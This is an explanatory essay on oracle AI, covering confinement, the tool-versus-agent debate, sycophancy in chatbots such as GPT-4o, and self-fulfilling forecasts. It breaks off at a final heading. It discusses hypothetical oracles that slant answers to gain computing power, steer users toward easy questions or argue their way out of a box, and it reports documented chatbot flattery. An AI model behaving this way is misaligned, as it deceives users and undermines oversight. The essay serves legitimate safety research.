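# Oracle AI: systems that only answer questions, and why they may be released or become authorities

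## What an oracle AI is and why people have wanted one

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that affects the world only by answering questions. It cannot control a robot, spend money or send messages to anyone but the person who asked. The idea comes from the study of what might go wrong with machines more capable than their makers. It appeals to people because, if the danger lies in what such a machine might do, one that only gives advice should be safer. The reference entry *Oracle AI* on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

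Two doubts about oracle AI have persisted. The first is that an oracle's owners might soon let it act, since a machine that acts is often worth more to them than one that only advises. The second is that people might come to do whatever the oracle advised, so that their power to refuse would hardly matter. Weighing either doubt requires being able to recognize an oracle, which is harder than it seems.

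### The 2012 definition

The main early treatment of the idea is *Thinking inside the box* (2012), a peer-reviewed article in *Minds and Machines* by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. They define an oracle as "an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions". Answering is itself an act, so the definition permits the effects an answer has when somebody reads it and does something differently, but rules out all others.

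Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also made three assumptions about how an oracle would be built, which *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) restates. The oracle runs on a single, spatially limited piece of hardware, such as one computer, so it has a definite location and people can put a boundary around it. Its operators can reset it to an earlier state, erasing whatever it has learned or planned since. Its background information sits in a detachable module that it can read but not write to. The reset matters most if the system might form plans that span many questions, because such plans require memory that lasts from one question to the next.

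None of this follows from the definition. A system that only answers questions could run on thousands of machines, never be reset, and receive a live news feed. The 2012 article also assumes that the oracle is at least as intelligent as a human. Kenton and colleagues, who treat that article as the foundation for their own work, drop this assumption to discuss existing language models. They also drop the requirement that the system only answer questions. Their "language agents" may produce any text, but only text.

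### Goals, rewards and resources

A goal, in this literature, is usually a utility function: a rule U that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. The textbook agent takes whichever available action *a* has the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and P(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* given that action.

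Reward, by contrast, is a number that a training process assigns to a system's behaviour and uses to adjust the system, so that highly scored behaviour becomes more common. A designer can at least read a utility function they wrote by hand. After training a system by reward, they know which behaviour the training favoured but, as Armstrong points out in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, cannot be sure what concepts the system has formed.

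Confinement, or boxing, means keeping a system cut off from the world except for one channel through which it answers questions. The isolation is never complete, because nobody could consult a completely isolated system. As LessWrong notes, the system remains causally connected to everything its readers go on to do.

More resources help with almost any goal. Extra money, computing power or time gives an agent more actions to choose from, so its best option can only stay the same or improve. An agent with a modest goal may therefore have reason to acquire more than its designers intended. An extreme example from LessWrong is an oracle whose goal is to hold correct beliefs. More hardware would serve that goal, and converting all matter outside the box into hardware would serve it better still, though this would kill the people who asked the question. The argument requires the oracle to have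 a goal whose pursuit reaches outside the box, and people have long disputed whether a question-answering system must have such a goal.

### Genies, sovereigns and tools

In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished the oracle from two other kinds of AI, which Katja Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), written for a reading group on the book. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may be long-range. Grace observes that, despite the name, an AI that did an office job and never took over anything would also count as a sovereign.

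If a hospital wanted shorter waiting lists, an oracle would propose a timetable. A genie told to shorten the lists would rebook the patients and then stop. A sovereign would run the bookings from then on, with the aim of keeping the lists short.

The distinctions between oracles, genies and sovereigns are blurry. A genie with the command "keep the list short" has a job that never ends, so it is hard to distinguish from a sovereign. An oracle's answer may be a complete set of instructions that willing staff can follow exactly. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thinks each kind could more or less emulate the others, so they differ as approaches to keeping control but hardly at all in what they could ultimately bring about. Grace suggests instead comparing systems by how far they act on a set of preferences and how far people have a continuing say in what they do.

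Tool AI is a different category. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, introduced the term in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The relevant part is in a 2012 forum post, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky describes both tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. An agent then executes that action, whereas a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the action, its likely consequences, and other options that scored well. His standing example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best. The user still does the driving, as LessWrong's *Tool AI* points out.

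Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles. The oracles he had read about were agents, either confined to a box or given a utility function carefully designed to make them try to answer helpfully. A tool, on his account, has no goals. So "oracle" describes what a system does to the world, whereas "tool" describes what goes on inside it. Google Maps is both, while an agent in a vault that replies by text is an oracle but not a tool. Grace's example of a tool that is not an oracle is a program that continually reads scientific papers and writes accurate popular books, without being asked questions or trying to reach any outcome.

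### The case for oracles

The simplest reason to want an oracle is that people still make the decisions. A driver who dislikes a suggested route can ask for another. A bad answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, which leaves time to get a second opinion. Some answers, such as mathematical proofs, can also be much easier to check than to find, so even an oracle that nobody trusts could be useful for those questions.

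Kenton and colleagues add that a system limited to text is less able to take control of its surroundings. They also say it might explain itself in ordinary language, but caution that it would need some incentive to give true explanations. Armstrong argues more modestly that boxing is worthwhile even if it is imperfect. He thinks a clever enough machine might talk its way out, but a good box takes away every other method of escape.

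Armstrong's most distinctive argument is that people with very different values could agree on what a safe oracle is. If libertarians, communists, Kantians, utilitarians, environmentalists and various religious groups each tried to build an agent they considered safe, each group would have to give it most of their own values, and the result would alarm the others. But he argues that they would all describe a safe oracle the same way, as a machine that stays in its box and answers questions accurately.

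Armstrong backs this up with a rough argument from Kolmogorov complexity, which measures a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A full account of any group's values would be very long, and a safe oracle does not need one. He concludes that a safe agent is harder to build than a safe oracle by "many orders of magnitude", but advises readers not to take the calculation too literally.

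That advice is sound, and his own paper shows why. To tell a machine to stay in its box, someone must define the machine, including whether it covers a copy of its code, a slightly altered copy, or a different program that behaves the same way. They must also define staying in, since waste heat may leave the box but a laser beam aimed at the outside world may not. The description of a safe oracle quickly gets long. Still, nobody has to settle a question of ethics to write it, so the point about agreement holds even if the claim about orders of magnitude doesn't.

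Agreeing on a specification is also much easier than meeting it. Armstrong says that designing a utility function to make an oracle safe is not much simpler than designing one to make AI safe in general, and that anyone who could do the first could probably do the second and wouldn't need the oracle. He therefore bases his case for oracles on partial safety measures, which are easier to add and combine when the AI is boxed.

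The agreement is also narrower than it first seems. The libertarians and the communists may accept the same design, but they won't agree on who should own it. Bostrom noted that people could misuse an oracle that worked as intended, and Grace records his further point that dependence on a single human makes it less obvious which kind of AI is safest. An oracle that answers whoever controls it is safe in Armstrong's sense, but it may be very bad for everyone else.

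### What counts as a good answer

Armstrong says the builders of a safe oracle would have to solve two problems, containment and accuracy. Accuracy is harder than it sounds, because true answers are not enough.

A useful answer has to be true, informative and understandable. Suppose an engineer asks whether a bridge will stand. "It will stand or it will fall" is true but gives her no information. Forty thousand pages of stress calculations may be true and contain everything she needs, but they are too long for her to search. "The design complies with the building code" is true, short and clear, but it is a terrible answer if the code doesn't account for the crosswinds in that valley. Whether an answer is informative and understandable depends on what the reader already knows and what she wants the answer for.

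A system that selects, from all the true things it could output, the few that a particular reader needs must have a fairly good model of that reader. This weakens the case for an oracle, because part of its attraction was that it would not need to know much about people. Grace describes a related difficulty for a genie that previews its plans before carrying them out, and it applies equally to an oracle that recommends a plan. A short summary has to leave out most of what the plan would lead to, and a machine that is wrong about what people care about cannot pick out the one detail that would have made them object.

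People can at least test whether an oracle's answers are true. Armstrong proposes asking only questions that humans could solve given enough time, and then thoroughly checking, say, a thousand of the answers. The testers must pick the sample at random after the oracle has answered, so that it cannot work out which answers they will check. If all thousand are correct, standard statistics gives 95 per cent confidence that the error rate for questions of that kind is below about 0.3 per cent. This assurance is useful, but the error rate is an average, and a rare error could still fall on the most important question. The test also does not cover questions that humans could not solve, which are presumably the ones people would most want an oracle to answer.

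Agreeing on what makes advice accurate is harder still. Communists and libertarians can agree on what would count as an accurate answer to "Will this bridge stand?", but it is much less clear that they can do so for "What should the government do about rents?" A LessWrong entry describes a taxonomy that separates predictors, which produce probabilities for future data, from question-answerers and from advisors, which compute what people ought to do. The entry treats building a safe advisor as no easier than building an AI that shares human values. If that is right, the agreement argument works best for narrow factual questions and weakens as questions move toward the kind that rulers and patients ask.

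### Hard cases

The definition looks crisp until one tries it on real software.

A program can run as either a tool or an agent without any change to its calculations. Karnofsky lists Rybka, a strong chess engine of the time, among the programs that work well as tools. It displays candidate moves with a score for each, and a person studies them. A short script that plays the top move through an online account would turn the same engine into an agent that acts only on a chessboard. He makes the same point about Watson, the IBM program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which could either buzz in and speak or just list its best answers.

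A weather model that publishes a forecast is also an oracle. Millions of people may carry umbrellas because of the forecast, but the model influences events only through its readers. If the forecast automatically closes a flood barrier, with no person in between, the model and the barrier together do more than answer questions.

A chatbot that searches the web before it replies fails the 2012 assumption about read-only information, because every search sends text to somebody else's computer without a person reading it first. Karnofsky would not object, since he allows a tool a small set of simple, safe actions, fixed in advance, for collecting data, and gives calls to a Google search interface as an example. This is reasonable when the actions really are few and simple, but less so as the list grows, because "fetch this page" and "submit this form" are technically similar. A chatbot that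 searched a stored copy of the web would avoid this problem. One that sends live requests is strictly speaking not an oracle, though it may be close enough for many purposes.

A model that writes computer code is harder to classify. Its output is only text, and a programmer who reads the code, understands it and runs it is using an oracle. If a script runs the code automatically, the model and script together act, with Karnofsky's "execute" step in place of "summarise". A programmer who pastes the code in without reading it falls between these cases. The decision is still formally hers, but the computer ends up in the same state as if a script had done the pasting. An oracle can thus become something very like a genie if its user stops checking the output, even though the system itself hasn't changed.

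Then there is a forecaster that predicts demand for hotel rooms, in a hotel whose booking system turns each prediction straight into a price. Considered alone, the model only answers the question "How many people will want a room on Friday?" Considered together with the booking system, it sets prices. (The prices then affect how many people want a room, which creates a separate problem for the forecast.)

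In all five cases, nobody could tell whether they had an oracle by inspecting the model alone. They would need to know where the output goes, what software receives it, and whether a person judges it before it has an effect. Kenton and colleagues concede that their distinction between language agents and "delegate agents", which act on someone's behalf in the physical world, "can be fuzzy", because somebody could connect the text output to physical machinery. Karnofsky had already accounted for this in his favourite example by specifying that "Google Maps" meant the complete software package, including the display. "Does not act" describes the model, software and people together, so changing any one of them may make the description false.

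### Two meanings of release

AI companies and writers on oracles use the word "release" differently. When a company announces the release of a model, it usually means that customers can now use it, which is better called publication. In the sense that matters for the first of the two doubts, to release an oracle is to give it the means to act or to end its confinement.

A company can publish an oracle without releasing it, by putting a question-answering model on a public website where it can only reply to visitors. If the company instead keeps a model off the market but lets it run commands on the company's own servers, it has released the model without publishing it, and outsiders may never hear about it. Counting product launches is therefore a poor way to find out whether oracles remain limited to answering questions.

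Publication makes release easier, though. Once customers can send questions to a model from their own programs, any of them can write the few lines of code that pass its answers to a booking system, a trading account or a command line. The developer then no longer decides alone whether the model stays an oracle, even if it built the model as one and meant to keep it that way.

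## Whether a system that only answers questions can have aims of its own

Developers and customers can turn an oracle into an agent by connecting its answers to other software. Some critics of oracle AI argue that any system good enough at answering questions would be an agent even without such connections, pursuing some aim through its answers, and that the aim might not be to inform whoever asked.

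### The search argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think", even if it only answers questions. He was replying to people who reinvent the oracle idea and, he reports, usually say the machine would not need goals because it would just answer questions.

The reason is the sheer number of things a machine could output. A reply of 200 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take 10^800 forms. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and most of the rest are false or beside the point. Yudkowsky measures the power of a search by how small a target it can hit in a large space. If S is the set of possible answers and T the set of answers at least as good as the one the machine found, one way to write this is

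power = log₂(|S| / |T|),

so a machine that finds an answer in the best millionth has a power of about 20 bits. The machine also has to choose which information to gather and which methods to try. On Yudkowsky's picture, it has to improve its own code as well.

People rarely notice the steps they take toward a goal when they answer a question. A woman who says "7:30" when a colleague asks the time does not feel that she is pursuing a goal. But she bought her watch, learned as a child to turn her head, and knew where to look. Yudkowsky thinks people imagine a question-answering system from their own experience of answering questions, which leaves out nearly all the work involved.

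The argument has three steps:

1. Finding a good answer means searching among many possible answers.
2. Some measure of success steers the search.
3. A capable system may find that it can raise the measure by changing the world, or by changing the people who question it.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for controlling advanced AI, gives two examples of the last step. In one, an oracle slants its answers to get more computing power, because that will make its later answers more accurate. As an invented illustration, suppose the oracle is scored on its total accuracy over its working life, and an official asks which of two research programmes to fund. The worse programme would give the oracle faster hardware. If the oracle answers honestly, it scores 0.90 on this question and on each of the next hundred, a total of 90.9. If it recommends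 the worse programme, it scores 0 on this question but 0.95 on each of the next hundred, a higher total of 95. Slanting the answer would lower the total if fewer than 18 questions remained after this one, so the result depends on how many later questions count towards the score.

In Sotala and Yampolskiy's other example, the oracle's goal is to answer as many questions as possible as fast as possible, so it steers people towards easy ones. A doctor might get a slow, confusing reply when she asks about a drug interaction and a prompt, charming one when she asks how to spell the drug's name, so that after a month she would mostly ask about spelling. Yudkowsky describes a more extreme outcome, a "universe tiled with tiny users asking tiny questions".

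Yudkowsky says people have proposed fixing this by adding a rule to the measure, so that any effect on the world except through answers counts as infinitely bad. But a running computer always has other effects. Its spinning hard drive very slightly moves things nearby, and small disturbances can grow, as they do in weather. Every option open to the machine, including a perfectly honest answer, therefore has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the measure can't rank one above another. A finite penalty would avoid this, but somebody would have to specify which effects count and how much. Yudkowsky concludes that building an oracle that behaves as its designers imagine is a hard problem, and much the same problem as making any powerful AI safe. He does not conclude that it is impossible.

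### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky knew this argument and thought it did not apply to his proposal. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* he calls the central passage vague and says it leaves out the analogy with ordinary software. Google Maps searches among many routes and uses a score to guide the search, so the first two steps of the argument hold for it, yet nobody worries that it will manipulate drivers into asking for shorter journeys.

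In symbols, Karnofsky's tool computes

a* = argmax U(f(a, D)),

where D is a fixed set of data, f predicts what would happen if somebody carried out action *a*, U scores that outcome, and the maximum runs over the available actions. The tool then displays a*. The maximising covers the routes and stops there. No part of the program looks for the *display* that would lead to the highest score. One could fit a utility function to the behaviour of Google Maps, as to any behaviour, but no such function drives it, and Karnofsky calls it a category error to describe such a program as wanting something. A tool may misread a question and rank the wrong option first. He simply sees no reason to expect deliberate trickery.

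The display also gives people a chance to reject a terrible plan. *Tools versus agents*, a forum post that restates the distinction, describes a hypothetical AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans, one to kill all humans and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent that scored the two plans equally might carry out either, but anyone reading them would know which to choose.

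Karnofsky was less certain that every form of advanced AI would allow this design. He thought, though not with high confidence, that intelligence involves considering and scoring actions before executing any. Where programmers can separate the scoring from the execution, they can replace the execution with a report. He did not think self-improvement changed this, since a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and become a better tool.

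Yudkowsky replied the same year. He accepted that a planning oracle that did not modify itself might turn out to be the best design, but he argued that it was not an obvious one and that its builders would still need the skills required to make an agent safe.

Yudkowsky replies in part that a planner's recommendations depend on how it searches, as well as on how it scores plans. Google Maps does not check every possible route, and a planner for harder problems could check only a tiny fraction of possible plans. He gives the example of the Rubik's Cube, for which it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and about another 15 to produce a computer method that solves every position in at most 20. A machine that could improve on human results like these would have to do original research and write its own programs, which makes it much less like a route planner than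 Karnofsky's short formula suggests.

An oracle's answers may also be too complex for people to check. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. If an oracle proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to confirm that the protein will fold as the oracle predicts. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey notes that an oracle might choose a plan beyond human comprehension, so somebody still has to design the oracle to be safe.

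If an oracle gives answers that people can't understand, its designers will want to require understandable ones. To select understandable explanations, the oracle needs a good model of its reader and a measure that covers what she comes to believe or do. Its search for answers then becomes partly a search for ways to affect her. If the measure is the accuracy of her beliefs, the oracle may select a gloomy prediction that comes true because she hears it. If the measure is how well things turn out, it may select a useful falsehood over the truth. If the measure is her happiness, it may select an answer that persuades her to take drugs.

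Yudkowsky's argument about how a tool reports its results is the stronger part of his reply. Google Maps can rely on a simple display because drivers already understand maps, but no such display exists for a new economic policy. The argument shows that a tool for hard questions may be difficult to build without a measure that takes its readers into account. It does not show that searching is enough to produce an aim, as Yudkowsky claimed in 2008, and Karnofsky's counterexample to that claim still stands.

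Karnofsky later became more worried about AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalls guessing that experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned, and that the distinction between tools and agents was likely one of them. He changed his view as he got to know the AI research community better. This is evidence about what experts had considered, but it doesn't bear on whether the distinction is sound. Drexler took a related position in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He observed that studies of very advanced AI had typically modelled it as a rational agent with a utility function, an abstraction that began as an idealised picture of human decision makers.

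### When a measure rewards influence

A system with a measure of success has a reason to influence people only if that measure depends on what happens after it answers. The system must also predict how its answer would affect what happens, and use that prediction when choosing what to answer.

A chess program meets neither condition. Its search is very powerful, and a score guides every step. Human players can win by unnerving an opponent, but a chess program doesn't try to, because its score covers only positions on the board. More computing power would improve its play without changing this.

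A comment on Karnofsky's proposal identifies where a more general system might differ. The function f could predict what would happen "if people carry out this action" or what would happen "if this computation outputs this action". For a single driver choosing a route, the two predictions hardly differ. But if ten thousand drivers use the same program, the first kind of prediction estimates how long the bridge route would take with one more driver on it, while the second takes into account that the program's own recommendation will send thousands of cars to the bridge and cause a jam. The second kind is more accurate, so a sensible engineer might well adopt it. The program would then compare its possible answers by the effects of giving them.

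Designers therefore can't rely much on the system's ignorance for protection, because a capable oracle that has learned from human writing will know a great deal about how people respond to what they read. They have more control over what the measure covers, but restricting it has a drawback. *Dreams of Friendliness* asks whether the oracle considers the consequences of its answers and cares about them as people do. An oracle that ignores the consequences may hand over a lethal recipe without a warning, but one that takes them into account has a measure that covers the future world, which its designers were trying to avoid. Yoshua Bengio later proposed a "Scientist AI", an attempt to build a powerful predictor that has no goals at all.

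So the third step does not follow from the other two. It might still hold for the systems people build, depending largely on how they train them.

### Recorded answers and human reactions

Developers can train a system to match answers that already exist. For a question *x* with recorded answer *y*, a common training rule adjusts the system to reduce

loss = −log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability the system gives to the recorded answer. Suppose a weather model learns from forty years of measurements. On every one of those days it had already rained or stayed dry, and no output of the model can change that. The model can only reduce its loss by predicting better. This protection lapses if its developers keep training it on events that its own published forecasts have influenced.

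They can also train it by reward on how people react. The training then adjusts the system to increase

expected reward = E[r(x, y, h)],

where *y* is now an answer the system has produced and *h* is the person who reads and rates it. A better answer may raise the reward, and so may one that makes a mediocre answer look better to that person. The formula contains nothing to tell the two apart. The reader's state of mind has become part of the measure, just as it did in Yudkowsky's argument about understandable explanations.

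Training on people's reactions can distort answers even if the system does no planning. If people give higher ratings to answers that praise them, training makes praise more common, whether or not the system predicts how praise affects anyone. In the third step of the search argument, a system works out that influencing people is useful. Training on reactions can produce some of the same behaviour through trial and selection.

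The training rule also does not determine what happens inside the system, as Armstrong pointed out. Training on recorded answers removes one incentive to influence people, but it does not prove that the finished system has no aims.

Modern chatbots get both kinds of training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the sequence for ChatGPT. The company starts with a model that has had its basic training and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. It then has the model write its own responses and rates them using various reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response.

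### Chatbots that flatter

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the facts warrant. It is the best-documented case of answers shifting towards what the reader will approve of.

OpenAI rolled out an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

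In its fuller account, OpenAI says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Tests before launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. User approval therefore helped both to train the model and to justify its launch. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figure for how much the thumbs signal contributed. It had also changed the model's use of memory and recent data at the same time.

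Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". He was right that the model's sycophancy broke OpenAI's published guidelines, but the evidence doesn't show that the model had goals. Training that rewarded pleasing answers would produce the same replies from a system with no goal beyond the current response, or with no goal at all.

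The problem extends beyond one bad update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used three sets of material to measure how often 11 models from several companies affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. One set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all chosen because forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of these cases on average. Another set was 6,560 statements describing harmful, dishonest or illegal actions. Among replies that explicitly took a side, a median of 1,432 per model, 47 per cent affirmed the action.

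The paper's headline claim is that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans", but this figure is probably in percentage points. On general requests for advice, humans affirmed users 39 per cent of the time, and the chart shows the models' average as 48 above the human rate. If so, the models affirmed users more than twice as often as humans did on those requests.

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who talked to a sycophantic version were about 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right and about 10 per cent less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people also trusted the sycophantic model more, were more inclined to use it again and rated its answers as better, so a developer who trained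 a model on those ratings would be training it to flatter.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, examines how much of that preference is present in three public datasets that developers use, in which people had chosen between chatbot responses. The researchers used a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user, after checking that a version of the grader matched human labels about 92 per cent of the time. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

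| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Real users voting on responses | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Much of this preference also appears when the user is right and agreement is appropriate. This counts against the simple claim that human feedback in general teaches models to flatter.

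The last column fits fairly well with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. When a user is wrong about a moral or personal matter, the people voting in Chatbot Arena clearly favour agreement, while the annotators slightly disfavour it. Ratings may depend a good deal on whether the rater is also the person whose conduct is in question. The comparison is imperfect because the datasets contain different questions, and Chatbot Arena usually compares two different models, one of which may be better overall. But GPT-4o's thumbs ratings also came from the people who asked the questions.

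Rewards from an automated judge can produce sycophancy, as human approval can. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with such rewards, using instructions that stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness, which they chose because these seemed likely to make the judge favour flattery. The model inappropriately agreed with users 2.95 points more often than when the instructions played those values down. In a separate test of 14 models, with no further training, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. These models evidently adjust their answers to the person asking. This is part of what an oracle would need to steer people, but predicting how an answer will affect someone is harder than fitting the answer to them.

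### From flattery to long-term aims

If sycophancy were an early sign of systems learning to manage their users, one might expect it to grow as models improve. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured flattery and agreement in GPT-4o and the later GPT-5.2 across 30 tasks, using another language model as the rater, and compared the two with models released at other dates. Both measures showed sycophancy on average, but neither showed a substantial upward trend over time. This is mildly reassuring, though it may only mean that developers are working harder to suppress sycophancy, as OpenAI promised to do after April 2025.

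Over a long conversation, a chatbot can seem more like it is pursuing an aim. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real chat histories and found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5 per cent of their messages. When one user mused about whether an AI that couldn't feel stillness could be sentient, the chatbot called this a huge potential angle in AI research and philosophy. The study covers people caught in delusional spirals, so it doesn't show how chatbots behave in ordinary use. A model with no long-term plan would also produce the same record if it flattered the user a little in each reply and based each new reply partly on its earlier flattery.

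An answer that loses the system approval now but gains it something later would be evidence of a longer aim. In the easy-question example, the doctor dislikes the confusing reply about drug interactions, and the oracle benefits only when she changes what she asks. A researcher could look for this by giving a model the same hard question twice, once alone and once as the start of a long series, and checking whether the answer gets worse when there are future questions to influence. The measurements of sycophancy do not test this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave each model one prepared message and graded one response. Cheng and colleagues studied longer conversations, but they chose which participants would get a sycophantic model, then measured its effect on people. These designs are good at finding answers that please, but they would miss an oracle that displeased someone for a while to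 gain something later.

Current training also does little to encourage such behaviour, at least where the reward is a thumbs-up for a single reply, because that reward doesn't depend on what the user asks next month. But developers can change the reward. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This should reduce flattery if people tire of it. Depending on how OpenAI carries it out, it might also extend the measure from one answer to months of a person's behaviour, which the easy-question example requires.

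## Answers that change the facts they describe

A forecaster with no aims can still change what it forecasts. Suppose a widely trusted oracle publicly predicts that a company's shares will double by Friday. People who read this buy shares, which pushes up the price and makes the forecast far more accurate than it would have been if nobody had seen it.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) is the standard account in machine learning of predictions that influence the outcomes they are about, which it calls performative. In one of its examples, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. A prediction can also make itself less accurate, as when a warning of heavy traffic sends drivers elsewhere and leaves the road clear.

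### A forecast that raises profits

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a simple case with 26 fictional companies. Investors and consumers react to an oracle's published forecast of a company's profit, so that

actual profit = 0.7u + 0.6o,

where *u* is the profit the company would have made if the oracle had published nothing, and *o* is the forecast.

Take a company with an undisturbed profit of 6. A forecast of 6 would be exactly right if nobody read it. Once people do, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, and the forecast is too low. A forecast that is still right after publication has to satisfy

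o = 4.2 + 0.6o,

which gives o = 10.5. This is the self-confirming answer, the one that comes true when people hear it and react.

Either 6 or 10.5 could be called the accurate forecast, depending on what it is for. A lender who wants to know whether the company can repay her next year needs 10.5, while an investor who wants to know how good the business is, apart from the publicity, would rather have 6.

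The oracle can reach 10.5 without searching for it, just by repeating the last result it saw. Suppose its operators publish a forecast of 6, observe a profit of 7.8, retrain the oracle on that result and publish 7.8 the next year. If the undisturbed profit is still 6, the company now makes 8.88. The next forecasts are 8.88, 9.53 and 9.92, and each round closes 40 per cent of the remaining gap. After twelve rounds of retraining, the forecast is within 0.01 of 10.5. The company's profit is then 75 per cent higher than it would have been, though nobody set out to raise it.

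### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this process comes to rest. They describe a model by its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts, and write D(θ) for the data that result when people react to that model. Each round of retraining then picks

θₜ₊₁ = argmin E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ),

so the new model is the best fit to the data that the old one helped to produce. A model is stable if retraining returns the same model.

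Their theorem makes three assumptions. The loss must curve upwards everywhere by at least γ, so that it has a single minimum. Its slope must change at a rate of at most β. People's reactions to a change in the parameters must shift the data by at most ε times the size of that change. If ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to one stable model, and the distance to that model shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round.

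For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the reaction has to be below 1. The reaction is 0.6 in the profit example. If it were 1.2, the forecasts would be 6, 11.4, 17.88 and so on, rising without limit in a bubble caused by the forecasts themselves.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the assumptions doesn't hold. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever, and no forecast is correct. A road might behave like this if it jammed whenever drivers expected it to be clear.

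Later work has extended the result. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining settles in a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) assumes that people react to a model's predictions rather than its parameters, which is surely closer to what people do. But a survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), still gives the original three assumptions as the conditions for ordinary retraining to settle, with no guarantee if one fails.

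These assumptions are hard to check because operators seldom know how strongly people will react. The framework also assumes that publishing the same model twice produces the same reaction both times, but investors who lost money on last year's forecast may react differently this year. Even when retraining settles on a stable model, the theorem does not guarantee that the result is good.

### A bank with two futures

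Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability *p*, the actual probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

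A forecast is self-confirming when f(p) = p, which happens at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The 60 per cent forecast is unstable. If the newspaper starts at 59 per cent and keeps retraining, its forecasts fall to 10, and if it starts at 61, they rise to 90. Retraining can therefore settle on a forecast of 10 per cent, which probably leaves the bank open, or 90 per cent, which probably ruins it.

Accuracy gives no reason to prefer either forecast, because each matches the true probability once people have read it. Both also earn the same score, 0.82, under the quadratic scoring rule, which for a yes-or-no question is 1 minus twice the squared error. Whatever determines the forecast therefore also determines what happens to the bank. With retraining, that may be only the number the newspaper happened to start with.

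An official who asks an oracle "Will there be a bank run?" is handing it a decision, perhaps without realizing it. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider such questions the worst to ask an oracle whose answers people will hear, because the oracle "is not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". Oesterheld and colleagues say that an oracle should ideally not think about influencing the world at all, or failing that should choose good self-confirming forecasts over bad ones. The second option is easy to endorse for a bank run, but people would disagree about which outcome of an election or a strike was good, and the oracle would need the kind of values its designers had hoped to leave out.

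### Drawing the incentive

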